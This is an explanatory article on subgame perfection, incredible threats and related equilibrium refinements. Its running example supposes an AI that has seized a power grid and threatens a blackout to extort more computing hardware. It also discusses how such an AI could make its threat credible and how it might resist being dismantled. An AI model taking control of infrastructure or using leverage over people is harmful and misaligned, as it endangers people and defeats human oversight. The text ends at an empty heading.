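# Subgame perfection and incredible threats

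## Threats as moves in a game

Subgame perfection is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced it in 1965. It is best known as a way to identify which threats a rational opponent should take seriously.

A threat is a declared plan to harm another party unless it complies with a demand. Carrying out some threats would also hurt the threatener. The economist Thomas Schelling gave examples in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), including massive retaliation against small encroachments, a costly strike over a few cents of wages, and a driver who threatens to bump any car that does not yield. Once the other side has refused, carrying out the threat can no longer make it comply, but would still hurt the threatener. A threat is incredible if, when the threatener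 has to choose, carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than backing down.

A warning, unlike a threat, only informs others of the speaker's own incentives. For example, a firm might say it will cut its price if a competitor does, when it would want to do so anyway. The competitor has an obvious reason to believe the warning. It is much harder to see why anyone should give in to an incredible threat, yet the definition of equilibrium that game theorists adopted in the 1950s allows for it.

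### The power-grid game

Suppose an AI system has gained control of a power grid and demands a concession, such as more computing hardware, from the humans who depend on the grid. It threatens to disable the grid if they refuse, but the grid also powers the AI's own computers.

To turn this story into a game, we have to specify who the players are, who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and how much each player likes every possible ending. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, formally defines games in which everyone sees all earlier moves. The definition consists of the players, all complete sequences of moves, a function that assigns a player to every point where play continues, and each player's preferences over the endings. Game theorists usually draw such a game as a game tree, with a branch for each available move.

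The tree for the power grid is small. The humans move first and either concede or refuse. If they concede, the game is over. If they refuse, the AI sees the refusal and then either backs down or carries out the threat.

| Ending | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Humans concede | 3 | −2 |
| Humans refuse, AI backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Humans refuse, AI carries out the threat | −5 | −10 |

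A payoff measures how much a player wants an ending, counting everything the player cares about. If the AI took some satisfaction in punishing a refusal, the −5 would already include it. The values are made up, and mostly only their order matters here, though their sizes matter once chance enters. The AI likes a concession best, the humans would most like to refuse and suffer nothing, and both like a blackout least.

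*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) takes winning a conflict to mean gaining by one's own values, whatever happens to the adversary. A blackout is therefore not a win for the AI merely because the humans lose twice as much as it does. After a refusal, the AI has to compare its own payoffs, which are −5 if it causes the blackout and 0 if it doesn't.

Both sides, then, want to keep the lights on. Their game is therefore not one of the two-person zero-sum games that the early theory handled best, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. An incredible threat makes no sense in a zero-sum game, because a move that hurt the threatener would help the other player, who would have no reason to fear it.

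The game tree omits the announcement of the threat because the announcement changes no payoffs. The tree also gives the AI no way to commit itself beforehand, so after a refusal the AI can still choose whether to carry out the threat, whatever it has said. The analysis would be different if the AI were bound by its threat.

### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player would do at every point where it might have to move. Osborne notes that a player could hand such a strategy to an agent, who could then play the whole game, whatever the others did. The humans have two strategies, "concede" and "refuse". The AI also has two, "back down if refused" and "carry out if refused", and it has one or the other even if the humans concede and it never moves.

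A complete strategy specifies what a player would do even at points that the strategy itself rules out. If the AI first had to decide whether to make its demand at all, it would have four strategies, and one of them would be to make no demand but to disable the grid if the humans refused the demand. That is an odd plan of action, and Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, grant that this use of "strategy" departs from the ordinary one. They suggest reading the superfluous part as the other player's belief about what would happen at the point that the plan rules out. Something similar holds for any threat that works. The other side gives in, so the threat never has to be carried out, and all that matters is what the other side believed would happen if it refused.

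A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. This standard test comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proved in his 1950 doctoral thesis that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may randomise (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994).

Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why Nash equilibrium is a minimum requirement for a prediction that everyone can share. If everybody believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would prefer to do something else, and the prediction would fail. This argument does not help in choosing among equilibria when a game has several.

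The power-grid game has two equilibria in pure strategies, which involve no randomising. We can find them by putting all four combinations in a table, with the AI's payoff first in each cell.

| | AI: back down if refused | AI: carry out if refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: concede** | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
| **Humans: refuse** | 0, 0 | −5, −10 |

Then check whether either player would want to leave each cell, given what the other is doing.

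- "Refuse, back down" is an equilibrium. By conceding, the humans would go from 0 to −2. By carrying out the threat, the AI would go from 0 to −5.
- "Concede, carry out" is an equilibrium too. By refusing, the humans would go from −2 to −10. By planning to back down, the AI would still get 3, so it gains nothing.
- "Concede, back down" is not an equilibrium, since the humans could refuse and go from −2 to 0.
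- "Refuse, carry out" is not an equilibrium either. The AI could back down and go from −5 to 0, and for that matter the humans could concede and go from −10 to −2.

Randomised plans add more equilibria, but the humans concede in all of them. Conceding lowers the humans' payoff by 2, while refusing lowers their expected payoff by 10 times the probability of a blackout. They are therefore willing to concede whenever they think that probability is at least one in five, and any AI plan that makes a blackout at least that likely after a refusal supports the concession.

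### Why planning the blackout costs nothing

In "concede, carry out" the AI gets its concession by planning to wreck its own power supply. This plan is a best reply because the humans concede, so the AI's payoff is 3 whichever plan it has. The AI would face the choice between −5 and 0 only if the humans didn't concede, so that choice doesn't affect its payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this to timing, because a Nash equilibrium requires each strategy to be best only at the start of the game, before anyone has moved.

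The AI's plan to carry out the threat does as well as the plan to back down only if the probability of refusal is exactly zero. If the humans refused even one time in a hundred, carrying out the threat would be the worse plan by 0.05 on average, and the AI would have a reason to switch.

Osborne and Rubinstein's example is a firm that has a market to itself and threatens a price war against any competitor that enters. A war would be the worst outcome for both, so if a competitor does enter, the incumbent does better by cooperating. Still, it is a Nash equilibrium for the competitor to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight, for the same reason as before. They also describe a bargaining game in which one player proposes a division of two indivisible units and the other accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.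 The responder can even get both units by planning to reject anything less, although a responder actually offered one unit would do better to take it.

Nash's thesis contains two interpretations of equilibrium, and neither gives much support to "concede, carry out" as a prediction of what people would do. In the one that became standard, rational players know the full structure of the game. But humans who know the payoffs know that the AI prefers 0 to −5, so they should expect it to back down. The other, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, does not require such reasoning. Participants from large populations play the game repeatedly and learn from experience which strategies do well.

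As Osborne explains for the entry game, a player who always gives in cannot learn from experience what would have happened otherwise. Humans could concede for years to AI systems that would have backed down every time, so the equilibrium might persist because people fear the threat and never test it. It is fragile, though, because if a few people occasionally refuse, by mistake or as an experiment, an AI that disables the grid does worse on those occasions than one that backs down.

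In the AI example, Nash equilibrium is compatible with the AI getting everything it asked for and with it getting nothing. The humans' own reasoning points towards refusal, as long as they have the payoffs right and the AI is free to back down.

### From Schelling to Selten

This problem went unsolved for a while partly because of how theorists wrote games down. John von Neumann, whose 1928 work began the modern theory, argued that any game tree reduces to a one-stage game in which the players choose complete strategies simultaneously. The four-cell table for the power grid is such a reduction. Myerson observes that such reductions tend to suppress questions of information and timing, and this one does, since the table doesn't show that the AI chooses after the humans have refused.

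Another part of the reason is that many theorists were working on a different kind of game. Nash had distinguished cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they cannot. According to the economist John Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, cooperative games got most of the attention at first. In a cooperative game the rules already bind the AI to its threat, so nobody needs to ask whether it would go through with it. Harsanyi had shown that, in Nash's theory, a threat strengthens a bargainer only if it would raise the opponent's costs of conflict by a higher proportion than the bargainer's own.

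Schelling worked from cases and used hardly any mathematics. He was interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out "either before the event or after". The threatener does have an incentive to bind himself to such a threat, because he never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. Schelling asked how anyone can commit himself in advance to an act that he "would in fact prefer not to carry out". Most of the essay is about ways to give up one's own freedom to retreat.

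He reprinted it in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book written with nuclear deterrence very much in mind. He wrote that strategists had learned that a threat must be credible to work, and that its credibility may depend on how much carrying it out would harm the party making it. But they had learned this slowly and without much theory, and Schelling complained that deterrence had no scientific literature comparable to the one on smog.

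Myerson points to a 1964 paper in which Selten noted that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, questions that the cooperative approach had assumed away. A similar remark appears in the 1965 paper that made Selten's name. That paper studied an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, under demand inertia, which means roughly that customers are slow to move when prices change. Firms in such a market set prices repeatedly, and their strategies have to cover many situations that never arise.

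In the same seminar, Harsanyi described Selten's insight that strategies could satisfy Nash's definition and still contain irrational choices. Selten's remedy, the subgame perfect equilibrium, applies Nash's test to every part of a game that forms a game in its own right, including the parts that play never reaches. Selten shared the 1994 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics with Nash and Harsanyi. In *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler credited him with excluding threats and promises that a player would have no interest in carrying out when the time came. In a recollection that Econlib quotes, Selten wrote that in 1965 he had not suspected that the oligopoly paper would find its readers almost exclusively through its definition of subgame perfection.

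## Subgame perfection and the definition of an incredible threat

To apply Nash's test to the parts of a game, Selten had to specify which parts count. A subgame is a part of a game tree that we can treat as a game in itself. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, gives three conditions for one:

- It starts at a single decision point.
- It contains everything that can follow from that point.
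- If it contains one of several positions that a player cannot tell apart, it contains all of them.

The last condition matters only when some moves are hidden. Suppose the humans could refuse either by doing nothing or by secretly building a backup power supply, and the AI couldn't tell which they had done. A game that started from the backup supply alone would give the AI knowledge it lacks in the original game. A game that started from both positions at once would need a probability for each, and the tree below those positions doesn't contain these probabilities. So neither position starts a subgame, and this is how some incredible threats pass Selten's test.

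In the power-grid game, each player sees every earlier move, so each of the two decision points starts a subgame. The humans' choice starts the whole game, which by the usual convention counts as a subgame of itself. The AI's choice starts a smaller subgame in which only the AI moves, choosing between backing down, with a payoff of 0, and causing a blackout, with a payoff of −5.

A set of strategies is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. Selten (1994), in *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, his Nobel lecture, expresses this through induced strategies. A plan for the whole game induces a plan for each subgame, namely the part that covers the decisions inside it, and the induced plans have to be best replies to each other. Osborne writes the condition as an inequality. For every player i, every point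 h where i has to move, and every other strategy r that i could use,

uᵢ(Oₕ(s)) ≥ uᵢ(Oₕ(r, s₋ᵢ)).

Here s is the proposed set of strategies, s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies in s, Oₕ is the ending reached when play starts from h, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. Nash equilibrium requires the same inequality only at the start of the game.

"Concede, carry out" satisfies the inequality at the start but violates it after a refusal, where the AI gets −5 by following its plan and 0 by switching. The equilibria with randomised plans also violate it there, because each requires a blackout with some probability q above zero, which gives the AI −5q instead of 0. "Refuse, back down" is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

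In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) justifies the definition by explaining that once play has reached a subgame, the other parts of the game no longer matter strategically. If an agreement is to hold without outside enforcement, it must also hold in that subgame.

The extra requirement matters only at decisions that the players never reach. Suppose a game is going as expected and a player finds that it could gain by changing the rest of its plan. Osborne points out that the player could have included that change from the start, so the original plan was not a best reply and the strategies were not a Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium therefore already requires optimal choices at every decision the players actually face, but not at the decisions they never reach. These include the decision to carry out a successful threat, which never arises because the victim complies.

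Selten originally called these equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called that name premature. He renamed them "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter test, trembling-hand perfection, which allows for small mistakes.

### Backward induction

We found the surviving equilibrium by listing all the Nash equilibria and discarding those that failed. Backward induction is quicker. We start with the last decisions in the tree and find the best action at each. We then replace each of those decisions with the payoffs from its best action, which shortens the tree by one move, and repeat until we reach the beginning. According to Slantchev, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used this reasoning in 1913 to prove that chess has an optimal solution.

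The AI makes the last decision in the power-grid game. Backing down gives it 0 and a blackout gives it −5, so it backs down, and we can replace its decision with the ending in which both sides get 0. The humans then choose between conceding, which gives them −2, and refusing, which gives them 0, so they refuse.

Slantchev analyses a crisis with one more move, where the method gives less obvious results. The first state decides whether to escalate. If it doesn't, both states get 0. If it does, the second state can give way or resist. Giving way gives the first state 10 and the second −10. If the second state resists, the first can attack, which gives both −15, or back down, which gives the first state −10 and the second 10.

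Backward induction starts at the last move, where the first state would back down rather than attack, since −10 is better than −15. The opponent can therefore resist safely and get 10. Escalation would then bring the first state −10, so it does better not to escalate.

This game has two other Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the first state escalates and the opponent gives way because the first state plans to attack, which is "concede, carry out" in a different setting. In the other, the first state does not escalate but plans to attack if it ever meets resistance. Nothing happens, just as in the subgame perfect equilibrium, but the plan to attack still fails the test. The opponent also plans to resist a state that would attack, although it would lose 15 by resisting and only 10 by giving way. Subgame perfection tests whole plans, so one equilibrium can satisfy it while another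 with the same outcome does not.

The same extension applies to the AI. Suppose it first had to decide whether to make its demand, and that making the demand had a downside for it, perhaps because the humans would supervise it more closely afterwards. Because it could foresee that the humans would refuse and that it would then back down, it would not make the demand.

Backward induction gives exactly one answer when no player is indifferent between two endings. Osborne shows that every finite game in which the players see all earlier moves has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium, and that an extended version of the procedure finds them all when there are ties. Backward induction needs a last move to start from, but the definition of subgame perfection also applies to games without an end.

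### Checking one change at a time

The one-deviation principle simplifies checking for subgame perfection. In a finite game in which everyone sees the earlier moves, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, at any point where they move, by changing only that action and then following their original plan. This avoids comparing a player's plan with every alternative, of which there are many when the player moves at many points.

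Slantchev proves that if no single change brings a gain, no combination of changes does either, so checking single changes is enough. Take a supposedly profitable plan that departs from the original at several points. From the last departure on, the two plans differ in a single action. We have already checked that no such change brings a gain, so the player can undo it at no loss. The same argument then applies to the departure before it, which is now the last. After finitely many steps we are back at the original plan, which must therefore do at least as well as the supposed improvement.

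In Slantchev's illustration, a player has five decision points with two actions at each. This gives 32 complete plans, but five checks are enough to compare one plan with all the others. The proof requires a last departure from the plan, so infinitely long games need a further condition. One sufficient condition is that payoffs arrive period by period and players discount later ones.

"Refuse, back down" needs only two checks because each player moves once, and either player would do worse by changing their move.

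The principle also helps when harm takes several steps. Suppose the AI could shut down five substations only one at a time, losing 1 with each shutdown, and could stop whenever it liked, while the humans had no further move. At every stage, shutting down one more substation and then stopping would leave the AI 1 worse off than stopping immediately. We can conclude that shutting down all five is no better than stopping immediately, without examining any longer sequence.

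### The definition

To make the definition of an incredible threat exact, consider the moment after a refusal. Let E be the threatener's payoff if it executes the threat, and let B be its payoff from the best alternative available to it at that moment. If further moves follow, calculate both on the assumption that everyone plays the same subgame perfect equilibrium from then on. The threat is incredible if

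E < B.

For the AI, E is −5 and B is 0. The 3 it would get from a concession is not part of this comparison, because the AI can no longer get that payoff after a refusal. Raising the concession's value to 300 would give the AI more reason to make the threat, but no more reason to carry it out.

An equilibrium can fail Selten's test without containing a threat in the ordinary sense. In an example from *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005), Smith chooses a disk size and then Jones does. Both want to match, preferably on Large. Both choosing Small is a Nash equilibrium when Jones plans to choose Small even if Smith chooses Large. Jones doesn't mean this plan to harm Smith, but he would abandon it if Smith chose Large, because he would do better by matching.

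Promises can fail for a similar reason to threats. Slantchev (2014) observes in *National Security Strategy* that a threat leaves its maker worse off when it fails to influence the other side, while a promise does so when it succeeds. If the AI promised to hand back control of the grid after a concession, the humans would have to ask whether it would still want to once it had the hardware.

An announcement of harm is a warning when E is greater than B. For example, an AI with its own power supply might gain from a blackout because the grid also runs a rival system. If it announced that it would cut the power unless it got its hardware, the humans should believe it, even if the announcement sounded like extortion. In a game with no commitment and no uncertainty, such an announcement is credible only if the speaker would want to inflict the harm anyway.

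A bluff about capability differs from an incredible threat, which concerns an action the threatener really can take. An AI that falsely claims to control the grid cannot choose a blackout, so the comparison between E and B never arises. Engineers could expose that bluff by inspecting the control system, but the inspection would not show whether a threat is incredible. An AI making an incredible threat might prove its control by switching off the lights for ten seconds, but humans who know its payoffs would still expect it to back down.

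A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it, as long as backing down would be worse. In a stylised model of the Cuban missile crisis, Slantchev has the United States blockade the island and the Soviet Union decide whether to run the blockade. If it does, the United States can fight, for a payoff of −10, or give way, for −15. War would be terrible for the Americans but better than giving way, so they would fight. The Soviet Union gets −5 from a war and −2 from respecting the blockade, so it respects the blockade.

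The power-grid AI would be in a similar position if the humans were going to dismantle it after it backed down, and it valued that outcome at −8. It would then prefer the blackout, which it values at −5. Humans who want an AI to back down therefore have a reason to make sure that backing down remains tolerable for it.

### When the victim would lose more

A blackout gives the humans a payoff of −10 and the AI a payoff of −5. After a refusal, the AI compares only its own payoffs, −5 with a blackout and 0 without one. It would make the same comparison if the humans stood to lose 1,000, so their larger loss is not a reason for them to give in.

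Slantchev discusses the reverse of this mistake, the common claim that a threat cannot be credible if it would hurt the threatener more than the victim. In his Cuban model, war hurts the Americans twice as much as the Soviets, but the American threat still works. The Soviets compare war with respecting the blockade, and the Americans compare war with giving way, so neither side's decision depends on which country would lose more.

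He applies the same reasoning to a modified game of chess in which a certain combination of moves by both players causes a disaster that is worse for each of them than losing. One player has already moved a queen into the dangerous position. The other threatens to complete the disaster with a knight unless the queen goes back. The player with the queen can ignore the threat, even if the disaster would hurt that player more than the opponent, because the opponent would have to make the final move and would rather lose.

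The more the humans would lose in a blackout, the surer they would have to be that the AI will back down. With a loss of 10, a one-in-five chance of a blackout is enough to make them willing to concede. With a loss of 1,000, one in 500 is enough. This is probably why the mistaken argument feels persuasive. In life there is nearly always some doubt, and when the possible loss is huge, even a small doubt can be reason enough to concede. But in the game as it stands, the humans know the AI's payoffs, so the probability of a blackout is zero and the size of the loss makes no difference.

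Rasmusen models nuisance suits, which a plaintiff with little chance of winning brings in the hope of a settlement. The plaintiff pays to file the suit and demands a settlement. If the defendant refuses, the plaintiff either drops the suit or goes to trial, which costs both sides money. In one of Rasmusen's examples, filing costs the plaintiff 3, a trial costs the plaintiff 14 and the defendant 50, and the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100.

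After a refusal, the plaintiff gets −3 by giving up and an expected −7 by going to trial (the average award of 10 minus 17 in costs). The plaintiff would therefore give up, and a defendant who realises this pays nothing, even though a trial would cost the defendant 60 on average, including the expected award. Rasmusen stresses that the defendant's costs could be far higher than the plaintiff's without changing the result. A greater fear of risk on the defendant's part would not change it either, since that too only makes a trial worse for the defendant.

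The victim's loss can affect whether a threat is credible if the threatener wants to cause that loss. In a variant with malice, Rasmusen's plaintiff gains a tenth of whatever the defendant loses. This raises the plaintiff's payoff from a trial by 6, to −1, which is better than the −3 from giving up, so the threat of a trial is credible. If the two sides settle halfway between the least the plaintiff would accept and the most the defendant would pay, the defendant pays 30.91. The defendant would like to deter the suit by threatening never to settle, because the plaintiff would not file just to get −1. But that threat is incredible, because once the suit is filed, refusing to settle would cost the defendant 60.

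In the power grid example, the humans would lose 10 and the AI would lose 5, so the AI would need to value each unit of human loss at more than half a unit of its own for malice to outweigh its loss. An AI that malicious would have different payoffs, and E would be greater than B in the ordinary way.

### When the threatener has already paid

The ordinary nuisance suit fails because the trial would cost the plaintiff another 14. In Rasmusen's version, which follows an idea of the legal economists Rosenberg and Shavell, the plaintiff pays the lawyer in advance, with no refund. The plaintiff has therefore already spent 17 when the defendant refuses to settle. Giving up would leave the plaintiff with −17, while going to trial would leave an expected −7, because the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100.

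| Plaintiff's payoff after a refusal | Give up | Go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suit | −3 | −7 |
| Malicious plaintiff | −3 | −1 |
| Plaintiff has paid the lawyer in advance | −17 | −7 |

Paying the lawyer early makes the threat credible, even though the trial is no cheaper and the award no larger. The payment lowers B from −3 to −17 and leaves E unchanged, so a plaintiff who follows economists' advice to ignore costs that cannot be recovered will go to trial. A defendant who faces an average loss of 60 at trial will pay up to 60 to avoid one, so a plaintiff who can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand ends up with 43 after costs. If the lawyer returned the fee to clients who dropped their cases, the plaintiff would again prefer to give up.

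The defendant can also pay legal costs in advance, which Rasmusen suggests may be one reason why large companies employ lawyers on salary. A defendant who has already paid for a defence expects to lose only the award of 10 at trial, and so would settle for at most 10, which would not cover the plaintiff's costs of 17. But the defendant then bears the cost of a defence even if nobody ever sues. The plaintiff also chooses when to start, and can pay the lawyer and make the demand before the defendant has prepared a defence.

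The AI could take the loss from its blackout in advance by permanently switching off the computers that depend on the grid before making its demand. After a refusal it would have −5 whether it backed down or not, so the threat would no longer be incredible. But the plan would be a poor one even if it worked, because the AI would lose 5 to gain a concession worth 3. Rasmusen's plaintiff faces the same limit, since the settlement has to cover the filing cost and the fee.

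Backup generators would make more sense if they cost the AI only 2 and fully protected it from a blackout. A concession would then leave it with a net gain of 1, and a refusal would leave it with −2 whether it backed down or cut the power. The AI would be indifferent between those two choices after a refusal. The plaintiff with a prepaid lawyer had a reason to go ahead because he might win an award, but the AI gains nothing from a blackout.

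### When the threatener is indifferent

If E equals B, the threat is not incredible by the definition, but the humans have no particular reason to believe it either. Backing down, cutting the power, and tossing a coin to choose between them are all best actions for the AI, so the first step of backward induction does not determine what would follow a refusal.

The result is a range of subgame perfect equilibria. The humans concede if the probability that the AI would cut the power is above one in five, refuse if it is below, and could do either if it is exactly one in five. Whether the generators were worth buying also depends on this unexplained probability.

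Osborne finds the same thing in the entry game when the incumbent firm gets the same payoff from fighting as from giving way. Both of the game's pure Nash equilibria are then subgame perfect, including the one in which the challenger stays out. He suggests thinking about experience instead. A challenger who had entered hundreds of times against similar incumbents, none of whom had fought, could reasonably expect the next one to give way too. A first-time challenger would take a risk by entering, and the payoffs alone don't determine how large that risk is.

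In the bargaining game over two indivisible units, any division can occur in a Nash equilibrium. In Slantchev's treatment of the game, subgame perfection rules out the threat to reject an offer of one unit, because the responder would get 0 instead of 1. It does not rule out the threat to reject an offer of zero units, because the responder gets 0 either way. There is therefore one subgame perfect equilibrium in which the responder would accept zero units and the proposer keeps both, and another in which the responder would reject that offer and each player gets one unit. The proposer does better to offer one unit if she thinks the probability that the responder would reject zero units is greater than one half.

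Some ties are harmless. The plaintiff with the prepaid lawyer demands exactly 60, which leaves the defendant indifferent between paying and going to trial. Rasmusen explains that theorists assume the defendant pays because otherwise the plaintiff would have no best demand. The plaintiff would want to demand slightly less than 60, but 59.9 would be better than 59, and 59.99 better still. When money comes in whole cents, there are two equilibria, with demands of 59.99 and 60, so the tie changes the demand by only a cent. But when the threatener is indifferent about carrying out the threat, the tie can determine whether the victim gives up anything.

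A very small change in payoffs breaks such a tie. If the AI's dislike of going back on its word lowered its payoff by 0.01, the threat would be credible and the humans would concede. If pressing the switch lowered its payoff by 0.01, they would refuse. Exact indifference is unlikely to occur by accident, but a threatener that has removed most of what it would lose by carrying out its threat may come close to it, and the humans would then have to know its payoffs very precisely.

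### What the verdict assumes

The original threat, with a blackout at −5, is incredible under four assumptions. A self-harming threat can still work, but only if at least one of these assumptions does not hold.

The humans know the AI's payoffs, but if they thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that it would prefer a blackout to a retreat, they would be willing to concede. The game theorist Robert Rosenthal made a related point about equilibria that depend on such threats. He interpreted them as cases in which one player believes the threat, and argued that this is possible only if the other player may not be maximising its payoff.

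The AI also cannot bind itself. Van Damme states this assumption explicitly for Selten's example, where the player who would have to carry out the threat cannot commit to it. To represent a binding threat, Rasmusen recommends adding the commitment to the tree as an earlier move, rather than going back to Nash equilibrium and accepting "concede, carry out". A modeller can then allow a player to commit to some actions and not to others, whereas dropping subgame perfection would allow every incredible threat at once.

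The power-grid game ends with the AI's choice. Like Rasmusen's version of the entry game, it is a single episode that nobody expects to recur. If other humans were watching, causing a blackout might win the AI concessions later, and −5 would no longer be its whole payoff. The game would also change if the AI could inflict the harm in stages and repeat its demand after each one.

Finally, the AI is assumed to be sequentially rational, which means that each choice it makes is the best one from the point where it makes it, given what it believes. Backward induction requires the humans to expect this even after the AI has done something a rational player would not have done. Van Damme calls this an assumption of persistent rationality, and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern already considered it very strong in 1944. Some theorists doubt that it is coherent. Others question whether a rational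 agent should choose this way, rather than settle on the best overall plan in advance and keep to it. An AI that kept to such a plan might cut the power at −5, and humans who knew this would have reason to concede.

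## Incredible threats that subgame perfection misses

Subgame perfection can miss an incredible threat when some moves are hidden. Suppose the humans can now concede, refuse and do nothing else (a plain refusal), or refuse and secretly build a backup power supply. Building the backup lowers their payoff by 1 but makes a blackout much less harmful. The AI learns that they have refused, but not whether they have a backup.

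| Ending | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Humans concede | 3 | −2 |
| Plain refusal, AI backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Plain refusal, AI carries out the threat | −5 | −10 |
| Refusal with backup, AI backs down | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal with backup, AI carries out the threat | −5 | −4 |

An information set is a group of positions that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. The AI's only information set contains two positions, one after a plain refusal and one after a refusal with backup, so its strategy must prescribe the same action at both.

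In this game the AI's ignorance shouldn't matter. The AI gets −5 from a blackout and 0 from backing down whether or not there is a backup, so its threat is just as incredible as it was when the AI could see everything.

### Why the bad equilibrium passes

"Concede, carry out" is still a Nash equilibrium. If the humans expect a blackout, a plain refusal would give them −10, a refusal with backup −4, and conceding −2, so they concede. The AI then gets 3 whatever it planned to do after a refusal.

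This equilibrium is also subgame perfect. Because the AI cannot tell its two positions apart, neither starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, and the AI's plan is a best reply in it. Bonanno (2015) explains in his textbook *Game Theory* that when a game has no smaller subgames, its subgame perfect equilibria are the same as its Nash equilibria. An action can then be "strictly dominated as a choice but not as a strategy". The blackout is the worse choice at both of the AI's positions, but planning it doesn't lower the AI's payoff if the humans never refuse.

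A small change to the tree makes subgame perfection rule out the threat. Suppose the humans first choose between conceding and refusing, and the AI sees this choice. After a refusal, the humans decide whether to build the backup while the AI decides whether to cut the power, and neither sees the other's choice. The endings and payoffs are the same as before, and the AI still acts without knowing about the backup. But now a refusal starts a subgame. In that subgame, backing down is better for the AI whatever the humans do, so "concede, carry out" is not subgame perfect. Van Damme uses a similar pair of games to show that subgame perfection can depend on differences that seem inessential.

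Games without smaller subgames are common. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a game theory course at MIT, notes that games in which players have private information about their own payoffs have no smaller subgames. In such games, subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria.

### Allowing for small mistakes

Selten himself addressed this problem with trembling-hand perfection, the stricter test from *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He assumed that players have a small probability of making a mistake at every information set, and that a mistake can lead to any of the available actions. Mistakes at different information sets are independent. Every position in the tree then has some chance of occurring, so a bad plan for an unlikely position lowers the player's expected payoff.

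An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such error-prone games as the probability of error shrinks to zero. Van Damme gives an equivalent definition, which requires a sequence of strategies that approach the equilibrium and each give every action a positive probability. Each action the equilibrium prescribes must be a best reply to every strategy in the sequence.

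Suppose the humans intend to concede but sometimes refuse by mistake, with or without a backup. As in the original game, planning the blackout then lowers the AI's expected payoff by 5 times the probability of a refusal. This loss shrinks as mistakes become rarer but never reaches zero, so "concede, carry out" is not trembling-hand perfect. But the equilibrium in which the humans refuse plainly and the AI backs down is trembling-hand perfect. A plain refusal remains the humans' best choice as long as the AI causes a blackout by mistake less than one time in seven.

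Selten's own example is a three-player game, now called Selten's Horse, which also has no smaller subgames. In its unreasonable equilibria, the second player never gets to move but plans, with probability at least 1/3, to choose an action worth 1 instead of one worth 4.

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, had people play this game for money. When strangers played 50 rounds with changing partners, 37% of plays ended in the outcome of the unreasonable equilibria and only 17% in the trembling-hand perfect one. In fixed groups, which played for longer, the figures were 73% and 10%. These results are weak support for trembling-hand perfection as a prediction of behaviour, but they aren't evidence that people believe incredible threats. All three players earn more in the unreasonable equilibria, which gave them a good reason to play that way.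 The most common choice among second players was to take the action worth 4 every time, as we would expect from Selten's criticism.

### Adding beliefs

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made players' beliefs part of the equilibrium. At every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player assigns a probability to each position they might be in. Each player's strategy must be sequentially rational at every information set, given those beliefs and the other players' strategies.

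Let m be the probability that the AI assigns, after a refusal, to the humans having built a backup. Carrying out the threat gives it an expected payoff of

−5(1 − m) − 5m = −5,

and backing down gives it 0. No value of m makes the blackout the better choice, so "concede, carry out" is not a sequential equilibrium. The earlier definition of an incredible threat, E < B, still works if we let E and B stand for expected payoffs. Here E is below B for every possible belief.

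In other games the belief m matters, so we need a way to determine it. When the humans refuse with positive probability, Bayes' rule sets m to the probability of a refusal with a backup divided by the probability of any refusal. If the humans refuse without a backup 3% of the time and with one 1% of the time, m is one in four. But if they are certain to concede, both probabilities are zero and Bayes' rule does not determine m.

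Kreps and Wilson filled this gap with small mistakes like the ones Selten used. They considered a sequence of strategies that give every action a positive probability, so that Bayes' rule always applies, and that converge to the equilibrium. The players' equilibrium beliefs must be the limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for these strategies. All the beliefs must come from the same sequence, so players cannot disagree about which mistakes are more likely.

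Economists still use this method. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) applies it to a market in which one side proposes a price and the other must infer an asset's value from it. The receiver needs a belief about that value even after a price nobody expected, because the proposer's choice depends on how the receiver would interpret the alternatives.

Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Van Damme reports that the sets of perfect and sequential equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs, but they can differ when payoffs tie. Suppose a blackout would lower the AI's payoff by 5 after a refusal with backup, but not at all after a plain refusal. An AI that was certain there was no backup would be indifferent between causing the blackout and backing down, so sequential equilibrium would allow it to carry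 out the threat. Trembling-hand perfection would rule this out, because even a tiny chance of a backup makes backing down strictly better.

### When the threat depends on the belief

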